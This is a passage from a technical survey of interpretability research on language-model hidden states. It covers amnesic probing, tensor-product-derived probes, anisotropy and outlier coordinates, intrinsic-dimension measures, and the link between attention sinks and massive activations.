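Removing many directions would harm almost any model, whatever information those directions carried, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. If removing part-of-speech information cut a model's accuracy at filling in masked words from 90% to 60%, and removing random directions cut it only to 85%, then only 25 of the 30 lost points would count as evidence that the model used part-of-speech information. In BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy on a property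 was a poor predictor of how much removing that property harmed the model. Probes could accurately read some properties that BERT's predictions hardly depended on.

So accuracy isn't even a rough measure of importance. The removal test also has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour may only mean that the model has a substitute, as with attention heads. Removal can also leave traces of the property behind or damage related properties. If a direction for nouns also carried information about how common a word is, removing it would take away both kinds of information, and both losses would harm predictions. The iterative method finds only what linear probes can detect. It would find nothing to remove from the four hidden states around (0, 0) in the earlier example, although two neurons in the next block could still recover the tag.

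### Probes built from fillers and roles

Most of these methods treat each probe as a separate object, fitted to one property. In August 2026 Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derived linear probes from an account of how the hidden states themselves might be built. The account uses tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky developed in the 1980s. A sentence consists of fillers, such as words, in roles, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has a vector. The representation multiplies every filler by its role and adds up the results:

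$$E=\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}$$

Let "dog" be (1, 0), "cat" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "The dog will see the cat" and "The cat will see the dog" become

$$E_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Simply adding the word vectors would give (1, 1) for both. Multiplying $E_1$ by the subject vector returns (1, 0), the vector for "dog", and multiplying $E_2$ by it returns the vector for "cat". In general, one multiplies by an unbinding vector $u_j$, whose dot product is 1 with role $j$ and 0 with every other role.

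Zhang and McCoy assume that a hidden state is a linear transformation of such a matrix, $h=W\,\mathrm{vec}(E)+b$, where vec writes the matrix as one long vector. A probe for role $j$ then has to undo $W$, unbind the role, and compare the result with the known fillers. All three steps are linear, so together they form a linear probe:

$$W_{\text{probe}}=F\,(u_j^{\top}\otimes I)\,W^{+},\qquad b_{\text{probe}}=-W_{\text{probe}}\,b$$

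The rows of $F$ are the filler vectors, $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$, and $u_j^{\top}\otimes I$ performs the unbinding.

To test this, they generated 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted the filler vectors, role vectors and $W$ so as to reproduce a model's representations of these sentences, and then computed the probes from the formula. These are accuracies in percent on sentences held out from the fitting:

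| Model | Role | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| ModernBERT | Verb | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Subject | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verb | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Object | 99.9 | 98.3 |

The constructed probes are nearly as accurate, though ModernBERT's subject probe loses almost 10 points. On small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, the largest loss was about 13 points, and in a few cases the constructed probe did better. The account fit the hidden states of large language models less closely, capturing 64 to 74% of the variance.

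These results are good evidence that probes for subject and object can draw on the same word vectors, which separately trained probes would not reveal. Fitting the account still requires labels for which word fills which role. The sentences also follow a single template, in which role and position coincide. Zhang and McCoy used the same account to construct activation patches, and these patches had effects on the model's output that correlated almost perfectly with those of ordinary patches. This supports a causal role for the structure more directly than any probe accuracy could.

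The account didn't cover part of speech, but it has a consequence for control tasks. If a hidden state contains a vector for each word and these vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends every word to any chosen tag, even a random one. The vectors for 77 occupations can be linearly independent in a space of 128 coordinates. An ordinary corpus has tens of thousands of words, too many for their vectors to be linearly independent, so a linear probe cannot store an arbitrary tag for each. The control accuracy of a linear probe therefore depends partly on vocabulary size, and comparing selectivity across datasets requires caution.

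### Standards for probing studies

Barez and colleagues propose six standards for research with probes:

1. Report control-task baselines.
2. Use the least expressive probe that serves the purpose, unless a more complex one has a justification.
3. Test causal relevance, for example with amnesic probing or activation patching.
4. Analyse the trend across layers as well as the peak accuracy.
5. Keep the presence of information apart from its use.
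6. Report how stable the findings are across random seeds and divisions of the data.

The 2019 pipeline study meets some of these standards. Tenney, Das and Pavlick analysed every layer and warned that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". But they used a two-layer probe without control tasks, made no interventions, and didn't report how the order varied between seeds. The standards also have to fit a study's purpose. Barez and colleagues accept probes without causal tests for detecting information, such as in audits or monitoring for deception, where a reliable signal is useful even if the model never uses it.

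## The narrow cone of hidden states in BERT and GPT-2

Unlike a probe, a study of geometry needs no labels, but it does need a measure. For word vectors the customary one is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. If hidden states pointed equally often in every direction, those of two random words would have a cosine similarity of 0 on average. Researchers call such a set of vectors isotropic, and one concentrated in some directions anisotropic. By this measure BERT and GPT-2 are strongly anisotropic, but much of the anisotropy comes from a handful of coordinates.

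### Random words with similar vectors

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words in every layer of ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. It was close to 0 only in ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters without context. Elsewhere it was positive and generally higher in upper layers. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in layer 12. In BERT, however, it was much lower in layer 12 than in layer 11.

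Ethayarajh concluded that the hidden states occupy a narrow cone and that anisotropy may be inherent to adding context. "Narrow" describes GPT-2's last layer better than the other layers, because a cosine similarity of 0.6 still means an angle of 53 degrees.

His main interest was how much a word's vector depends on its context. He measured this by self-similarity, the average cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 would normally mean that context hardly matters. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the occurrences of this word are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words in the same layer:

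$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^{*}(w)=\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)-\mathrm{Baseline}$$

The corrected figure fell towards the upper layers of all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh took this as evidence that the models don't simply pick one of a few stored senses for each word.

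### A few very large coordinates

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can check which coordinates it comes from. For the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) it is

$$\frac{100\cdot100+1\cdot(-1)}{10001}=0.9999-0.0001=0.9998$$

The first coordinate supplies practically everything. Dropping it leaves 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine in this way for BERT, GPT-2 and two other transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each has hidden states with 768 coordinates. They averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia:

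| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate (%) | Share from the three largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35.1 | 73.6 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 0.382 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3 | 94.5 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

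If all coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine, any three would account for 0.4% of it. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

They call anisotropy an artifact of the cosine's sensitivity to outliers. This is a slight overstatement, because 0.25 is still well above 0 and the large coordinates are real features of the vectors. But the finding rules out a cone that involves the whole space.

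The large coordinates also affect which words look alike. In BERT's layer 11, cosines computed without a single one of these coordinates explained only about 5% of the variance in the original cosines. A word's nearest neighbours in that layer would therefore give little information about the other 767 coordinates.

Ethayarajh's correction doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two words are equally common, and one always has the vector (100, 1) and the other (100, −1). Context has no effect on either word, so the self-similarity is 1. Random pairs have a cosine of 1 half the time and 0.9998 otherwise, which gives a baseline of 0.9999. The corrected self-similarity is therefore 0.0001, as though the vectors depended entirely on context. Without the first coordinate, the baseline is 0 and the corrected value is 1. Subtracting the baseline removes the cosines' common offset, but the large coordinate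 has also shrunk the differences between them.

Something similar evidently happened in the real models. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analysis after removing five coordinates, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in all layers, including GPT-2's last layer. So the upper layers retain a word's identity, and the near-zero value for GPT-2 is mostly a result of how similarity was measured.

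Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models depend on these coordinates by setting single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine changed the predictions very little. Removing a dominant coordinate often had more effect than removing an ordinary one, but the effect was still small relative to that coordinate's influence on the cosine. This mismatch was milder in BERT. The values of the dominant coordinates depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or comes first in the text, a pattern that recurs in later work on massive activations.

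A simple remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, although earlier researchers had inferred from raw cosines that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a lot.

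### Isotropy within clusters

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces in the same clouds of hidden states. They argued that isotropy exists within the clusters, though not across the whole space. If a cloud consisted of several round clusters on one side of the origin, its vectors would all point roughly the same way, but no direction would stand out within each cluster.

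Rajaee and Pilehvar ran a similar test in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021). They divided the hidden states into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean, and measured the isotropy of what remained. BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that a difference in measures may explain the disagreement, since Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity.

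The algebra supports them. For two tokens drawn independently, the average cosine is

$$\mathbb E[\cos(u,v)]=\Big\lVert\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big]\Big\rVert^2$$

which is the squared length of the average direction. It is 0 whenever the directions cancel, whatever the shape of the cloud. Subtracting a cluster's mean makes them cancel at least approximately, so an average cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a centred cluster is round.

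Rajaee and Pilehvar's own measure takes length into account as well:

$$F(u)=\sum_i e^{u\cdot w_i},\qquad I=\frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}$$

The $w_i$ are the hidden states and $u$ runs over the main axes of the cloud. $I$ is close to 1 if the cloud is isotropic. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, have an average cosine of 0. But $F$ is 22.1 along the first axis and 5.1 along the second, so $I$ is 0.23.

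Several researchers, including Ethayarajh, have suggested training models to be more isotropic. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) urges caution because strict isotropy requires the same spread in every direction, which is incompatible with clusters. If sentences with a positive tone lie near (1, 0) and negative ones near (−1, 0), the spread is mostly along the first coordinate, and a linear classifier relies on that spread to separate them. Making these points isotropic would mean shrinking the gap between the two groups or adding an equal spread unrelated to tone.

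*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studies models that produce one vector per text, and its results also support the view that the best degree of isotropy depends on the task. More isotropy has helped search, but it does not necessarily help clustering.

### Does self-attention cause anisotropy?

An early explanation was that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens away from the current prediction, which over time could move all vectors in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* on models where rare tokens should matter less. They found high average cosine similarities in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, in speech models, where the average was at least 0.2 in every layer, and in several image models. Image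 models built on convolutions instead of attention were mostly isotropic.

Godey and colleagues then tracked the queries and keys of a BERT model during training. In almost all heads, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions. The dot products between queries and keys grew, and attention became sharper, with more of the weight going to a few tokens. They propose that sharp attention is useful and that anisotropy is a by-product of it.

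One step in this account needs more support. Write each key as the average key plus a remainder, $k_j=\bar k+\varepsilon_j$. The score of a query $q$ is then

$$q\cdot k_j=q\cdot\bar k+q\cdot\varepsilon_j$$

The first term is the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 102 and 100. Larger dot products between the averages therefore can't sharpen attention by themselves. A large average query can sharpen it if the keys differ along the query's direction. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlation, not causation, and haven't proved that sharp attention is impossible without anisotropy.

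In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), Machina and Mercer dispute the general claim. They found isotropic hidden states in the larger models of Pythia, a family of openly available decoders. Among the image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT also appeared isotropic, and ViT had low cosines in all layers. If "inherent" means unavoidable, a single trained transformer without anisotropy refutes the general claim. Both papers are compatible with the weaker claim that self-attention makes anisotropy more likely.

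### Intrinsic dimension and spread

Another property of the cloud is its intrinsic dimension, which *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines as the smallest number of variables needed to describe where a point lies in it with minimal loss of information. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 even if it winds through a 768-dimensional space.

One method estimates it from each point's two nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first, then in a cloud of intrinsic dimension $d$ with locally even density

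$$P(\mu>x)=x^{-d}$$

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a surface the fraction is a quarter, and in three dimensions an eighth. The researcher computes the ratio of these two distances for each point and finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the ratios. The calculation uses only distances, so moving the whole cloud of points away from the origin does not change the result, although it can bring the average cosine between points arbitrarily close to 1.

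A third type of measure looks at how evenly the variance is distributed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) analyses one called IsoScore\*. Leaving out a step that stabilises the estimate, the score reduces to

$$\frac{1}{d-1}\left(\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}-1\right)$$

where $d$ is now the number of coordinates and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main axis of the cloud. The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if only one of them is above zero. The three measures can disagree completely, as four simple clouds in three dimensions show:

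| Cloud | Average cosine | IsoScore\* | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid ball around the origin | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The same ball, far from the origin | near 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ball around the origin, stretched tenfold along one axis | 0 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Hollow sphere around the origin | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the cosine detects the shift, only IsoScore\* detects the stretching, and only the intrinsic dimension detects that the sphere is hollow. None of them identifies the direction involved. Rotating the stretched ball leaves its IsoScore\* at 0.02, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* makes the general objection that the score measures how much anisotropy there is but not where it lies. To find out whether a few coordinates are responsible, a researcher still needs a breakdown like Timkey and van Schijndel's.

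In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) measured the intrinsic dimension at each layer of transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In both, the dimension rises to a peak in the earlier layers and then falls, and the hidden states express semantic information best where this first peak ends. A researcher could therefore choose a promising layer without labels by looking for a relative minimum after the peak, which average cosine doesn't make possible. Because the evidence comes from protein and image models, the rule would need to be tested separately on BERT or GPT-2.

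*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) measured the path that hidden states take while a language model reasons. It reports an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for every subject area and model size tested, although the number of dimensions that the paths occupy overall varied widely. The two can differ, just as a spiral staircase follows a one-dimensional curve through three-dimensional space. However, estimates based on nearest neighbours tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and points are scarce, so the method may partly explain why the intrinsic dimension varied so little.

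*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the linear map that best turns one layer's hidden states into the next layer's. In GPT-2 and two more recent decoders, the map used far fewer directions in the middle layers, while in RoBERTa, an encoder, it used many throughout. The number of directions describes the layers' operations, and the hidden states themselves can remain high-dimensional even where the estimated map has few strong directions.

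### One architecture with three training objectives

BERT and GPT-2 differ in their training data, in which tokens an attention head can draw on, and in what they learned to predict, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences. Voita, Sennrich and Titov controlled for some of them in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) by training the same architecture to translate, predict the next token, and fill in masked tokens.

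The last layer is used differently under each training objective. A model that predicts the next token has to turn the hidden state of "Dogs" into a prediction of "bark". A model that fills gaps has to recover each missing word from the hidden state at the same position. A translation encoder makes no prediction from its last layer, because a decoder uses the hidden states to produce the translation.

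Voita, Sennrich and Titov estimated how much information each layer's hidden states carry about the original token. In the next-token model, this information declined from layer to layer as the model formed its prediction. In the gap-filling model, it declined at first, while the hidden states took in context, then recovered in the top layers. Low self-similarity in GPT-2's upper layers could therefore partly reflect its training objective, as well as the effect of the large coordinates. These estimates can't describe the shape of the cloud, but they measure something the training objective directly explains, which cosine similarity does not.

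### Two-dimensional plots

Many papers support claims about clusters and cones with plots that reduce hundreds of coordinates to two or three. The most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions with the largest variance. Take the points (90, 1), (110, 1), (90, −1) and (110, −1), where the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes nouns from verbs. The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Reducing the data to one dimension retains 99% of the variance but puts every noun at the same point as a verb. Large coordinates can dominate plots of hidden states like GPT-2's in the same way. Cai and colleagues found their clusters and cones in a space that PCA had reduced to three dimensions.

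Godey and colleagues plotted queries and keys along directions computed from both groups together, which could favour a direction that merely separates the groups. They therefore repeated the plots with directions computed from the queries alone and from the keys alone, and the drift was still visible.

Another popular method, t-SNE, tries to keep each point's close neighbours close but represents larger distances less accurately. The sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot and the gaps between them are therefore unreliable, and some settings produce clumps in data that have none. No method can avoid distortion altogether. A plane can hold at most three points that are all equally far from one another, while a space with 768 coordinates can hold 769, so a flat plot of ten equally distant clusters has to show some pairs as closer than others.

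## Tokens that draw most of the attention, and the hidden states behind them

BERT's input contains a separator token, [SEP], that marks the end of each part of a text. The token has no meaning of its own, yet Clark and colleagues found that it receives more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so the two together would have received 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In decoders, attention concentrates in a similar way, usually on the first token of the text. Researchers have traced this concentration in decoders to a few very large values in the token's hidden state, which also affect some measures of the geometry of hidden states.

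### Attention that does nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head that links direct objects to their verbs has to put its weight somewhere even when the current word isn't an object. In BERT, most of that weight goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op" in such cases, meaning that it has no effect.

They also found evidence against another explanation, that [SEP] collects information about the whole text for other heads to use. If it did, [SEP] should attend broadly to the text, but more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP]. They then measured the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so slightly raising or lowering it would barely change BERT's output.

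### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a token can have a large weight and little effect. They wrote a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, and $f$ combines the value matrix, its bias and the output matrix. What token $j$ adds is the vector $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, so they measured the length of this vector instead of the weight alone. If a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "bark" a weight of 0.2, but $f$ has length 0.1 for [SEP] and 2 for "bark", then [SEP] contributes 0.08 and "bark" 0.4.

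They applied this measure to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia texts from Clark and colleagues' study. The contribution of [SEP] was generally small. The rank correlation between its weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, so the heads that attend to [SEP] most also tend to give it the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

This supports the no-op proposal, but it is not entirely independent of the gradient evidence. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, the gradient with respect to a single weight is

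$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot f(x_j)$$

A short $f(x_j)$ therefore keeps the gradient small, whatever the rest of the network does with the head's output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect for common words. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus limits the influence of very frequent words mainly through short vectors rather than low weights. In a German-English translation model, the new measure also matched words with their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

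The correction is modest for most tokens, since the length of $f(x)$ typically varies by about 22% around its average within a head. The measure also ignores direction, so it misses cancellation between long vectors that point in opposite directions, such as the contributions of paired brackets in the models of Wen and colleagues. Still, the heatmaps are a badly misleading measure of importance for [SEP].

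### The first token in decoders

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) described the corresponding pattern in decoders, where some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token, often a special token that marks the beginning of the text. The first token is the only one that every position in a decoder can attend to. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reported that sinks occur in models of many kinds and sizes.

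A head's sink score for the first token is the average weight that the token receives from all $T$ positions of a text:

$$\text{sink score}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{t1}$$

In a text of 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a score of 0.07. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if its score is at least 0.3, and define a layer's sink rate as the share of its heads that have one. In the middle layers of several models, the sink rate is close to 1.

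*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found single hidden-state coordinates with values between a thousand and a million times the typical size. These massive activations occur mostly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops, and they are nearly the same whatever the text. The paper also found that they tend to appear together with attention sinks. The large coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2 are an earlier example of massive activations.

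Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how one can lead to the other. Most current decoders use pre-normalisation, in which each block first rescales its input. The usual operation is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. (A learned scaling factor for each coordinate follows, which one can merge with the next matrix.) Take two tokens with massive activations in their first two coordinates:

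| Hidden state | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| (300, 400, 2, −1) | (1.2, 1.6, 0.008, −0.004) |
| (600, 800, −3, 5) | (1.2, 1.6, −0.006, 0.010) |

The two large coordinates determine almost the entire result, and the differences between tokens in the other coordinates nearly vanish. Massive activations in real models also keep an almost fixed ratio to one another, like the 3 to 4 in this example. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector for such a token in every text and computes nearly the same key from it. During training, a head can learn queries that match this key whenever there is nothing else to attend to. The value vector is also nearly constant, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe its length as close to zero, which would make the sink a no-op like the one in BERT.

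A constant key produces a sink only in some heads. Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the constant key than to the other keys, while in heads without a sink they are about equally far from the constant key and the others. They show this in t-SNE plots, which are unreliable for comparing distances, so the account needs support from their later experiments.

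### Entropy in the middle layers

A separate line of research measured how hidden states use the available directions. Put the hidden states of a text into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. For any direction, one can add up the squared lengths of the rows' projections onto it. The largest possible sum is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the matrix's first singular value. The next, $\sigma_2^2$, is the largest sum for a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Matrix entropy is the entropy of their shares:

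$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

If 101 tokens have hidden states of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, every share is 1/101 and the entropy is 6.66 bits. If all the hidden states lie on one line, the entropy is 0.

Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, reported that this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of language models and later recovers, a pattern known as a compression valley. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, hidden states from these middle layers work best for tasks such as search and classification. Skean and colleagues suggested that the model discards irrelevant information there, but had no causal evidence.

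In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed that massive activations cause both the valleys and the sinks. For the valleys they have a proof. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the others align with it, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to 1 if they all lie on the same line:

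$$\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. The theorem states that

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

To see why, project all rows onto the direction of the first token. Its own projection contributes $M$, and the others contribute $\alpha R$ in total. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum for any direction, it can't be smaller than the sum for this one. All the squared singular values add up to $M+R$, so with $c=M/R$ the share of the first is at least

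$$p_1\ge\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

For a ratio $c$ of 100 and no alignment, this gives 100/101, or 0.990. The paper calls $c$ a norm ratio, but it is the first token's squared length divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In the example with 101 perpendicular tokens, $c$ reaches 100 when the first token grows to length 100, since $M$ is then 10,000 and $R$ is 100. The entropy falls from 6.66 to 0.15 bits.

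The other 100 hidden states in this example are unchanged and still perpendicular to one another, so a fall in matrix entropy does not prove that a model has compressed what it represents about the text. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open decoder, the bound came very close to the measured entropy even without the alignment term, so the first token's length accounts for almost the entire entropy valley in that model.

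This weakens the link that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues draw between compression and performance. They divide a model's depth into three phases, in which the model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it, and finally refines it for the next prediction. As evidence, they report that linear probes and 32 embedding tasks give their best results between 25 and 75% of the way through the layers, while text prediction keeps improving up to the last layer. These findings are useful for knowing which layers suit which task, but the massive activation itself doesn't explain the good results in the middle layers, because a nearly constant vector at the first token can't help a classifier tell texts apart.

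### Removing the massive activation

The theorem doesn't cover attention, so the evidence for the claim about sinks is experimental. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six decoders with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. The length of the first token's hidden state rose steeply in the early layers, while entropy fell and the sink rate rose. In Pythia models, all three patterns appeared together around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training. One of the six decoders, Gemma 7B, developed the same imbalance differently, because the first token's hidden state was long from the beginning and the early layers shortened those of the other tokens.

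They then correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Across models, changes in the first token's length had an average correlation of −0.9 (standard deviation 0.18) with changes in entropy and 0.58 (standard deviation 0.25) with changes in the sink rate one layer later. LLaMA3 8B distorted both averages because its first token is very long in almost every layer, which leaves hardly any changes to correlate. The strong correlation with entropy adds little to the proof, since a sufficiently long first token has to lower the entropy. The much weaker correlation with sinks is not mathematically necessary.

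The ablation, whose main example is again LLaMA3 8B, provides better evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token. That token's hidden state then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. Entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, dropped to 0.

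The paper's units for entropy are unclear. The text gives the entropy in bits, but the caption of the main comparison describes it as normalised, which would make it a fraction of the possible maximum. The difference between 0.02 and 0.5 is large either way, but the estimate of how much compression the ablation prevented depends on the units. At 0.5 bits, at least 89% of the total squared length would still lie along one direction, whereas at half the maximum it would be spread much more evenly.

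Other models needed more than one ablation. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing a single stage only partly reduced the compression. The paper also mentions exceptions in which sinks remained after the compression was gone. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with its full title, which calls the two phenomena "two sides of the same coin".

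### Models with only one of the two

In March 2026, Sun and colleagues tested the connection by training new models. Each had about 7 billion parameters and followed Llama's design except for one change to the architecture or training. The table gives some of the results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

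| Training setup | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-normalisation | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Block outputs normalised as well | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| The same, but with only queries and keys normalised at the input | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
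| Gate on each head, computed from the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |

The percentages are averages over all layers and count a sink anywhere in the first half of a text, so they aren't comparable with the sink rates for LLaMA3 8B.

Pre-normalisation rescales what enters a block but not what the block adds to the residual stream, so a block can add huge values. Normalising the outputs too reduced the largest activation by a factor of seven but hardly changed the share of heads with a sink. DynamicTanh limits each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink all the others as it does under RMSNorm. The model trained with it had more sinks than the standard one. It still used the first token as a sink, so it must have made that token's key recognisable in some other way, which Sun and colleagues did not identify.

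The reverse case, massive activations without sinks, appeared when the training loss included only predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of context. The share of heads with a sink dropped to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks help a head concentrate on nearby words by taking up weight that would otherwise go to distant ones. However, they measured sinks in texts of 64 tokens, and these models had never been trained to predict at such early positions. The models might still have sinks in the long texts they were trained for, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for sinks without massive activations.

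The gate results are the best evidence for the old no-op proposal. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, which can be close to 0. When the model computed this number from the current hidden state, it could switch a head off whenever the head had nothing to contribute, and both sinks and massive activations nearly disappeared. A gate with the same setting for every input can't switch a head off for some inputs and not others, and most of the sinks remained with such gates. OpenAI's GPT OSS models instead give each head a learned extra logit that can absorb attention without any token receiving it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks at the first token in these models, so a way to absorb surplus attention isn't always enough to remove sinks.

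Head size also mattered. With 8 coordinates per head instead of 128, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, which fits the idea that a head needs enough coordinates to separate the sink's key from the others. But perplexity rose to 11.3, so the change harmed language modelling. The claim that one can suppress either phenomenon without harming performance applies only to particular changes and is based only on perplexity.

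The 2025 ablation and the 2026 training runs test different causal claims. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues altered a finished model, whose heads had already learned queries that match the key produced by a massive activation. Removing the activation changes the key, so the queries no longer match it. Sun and colleagues changed the training conditions, so their models could learn to produce sinks another way. A massive activation can therefore cause the sinks in LLaMA3 8B without being necessary for sinks in general.

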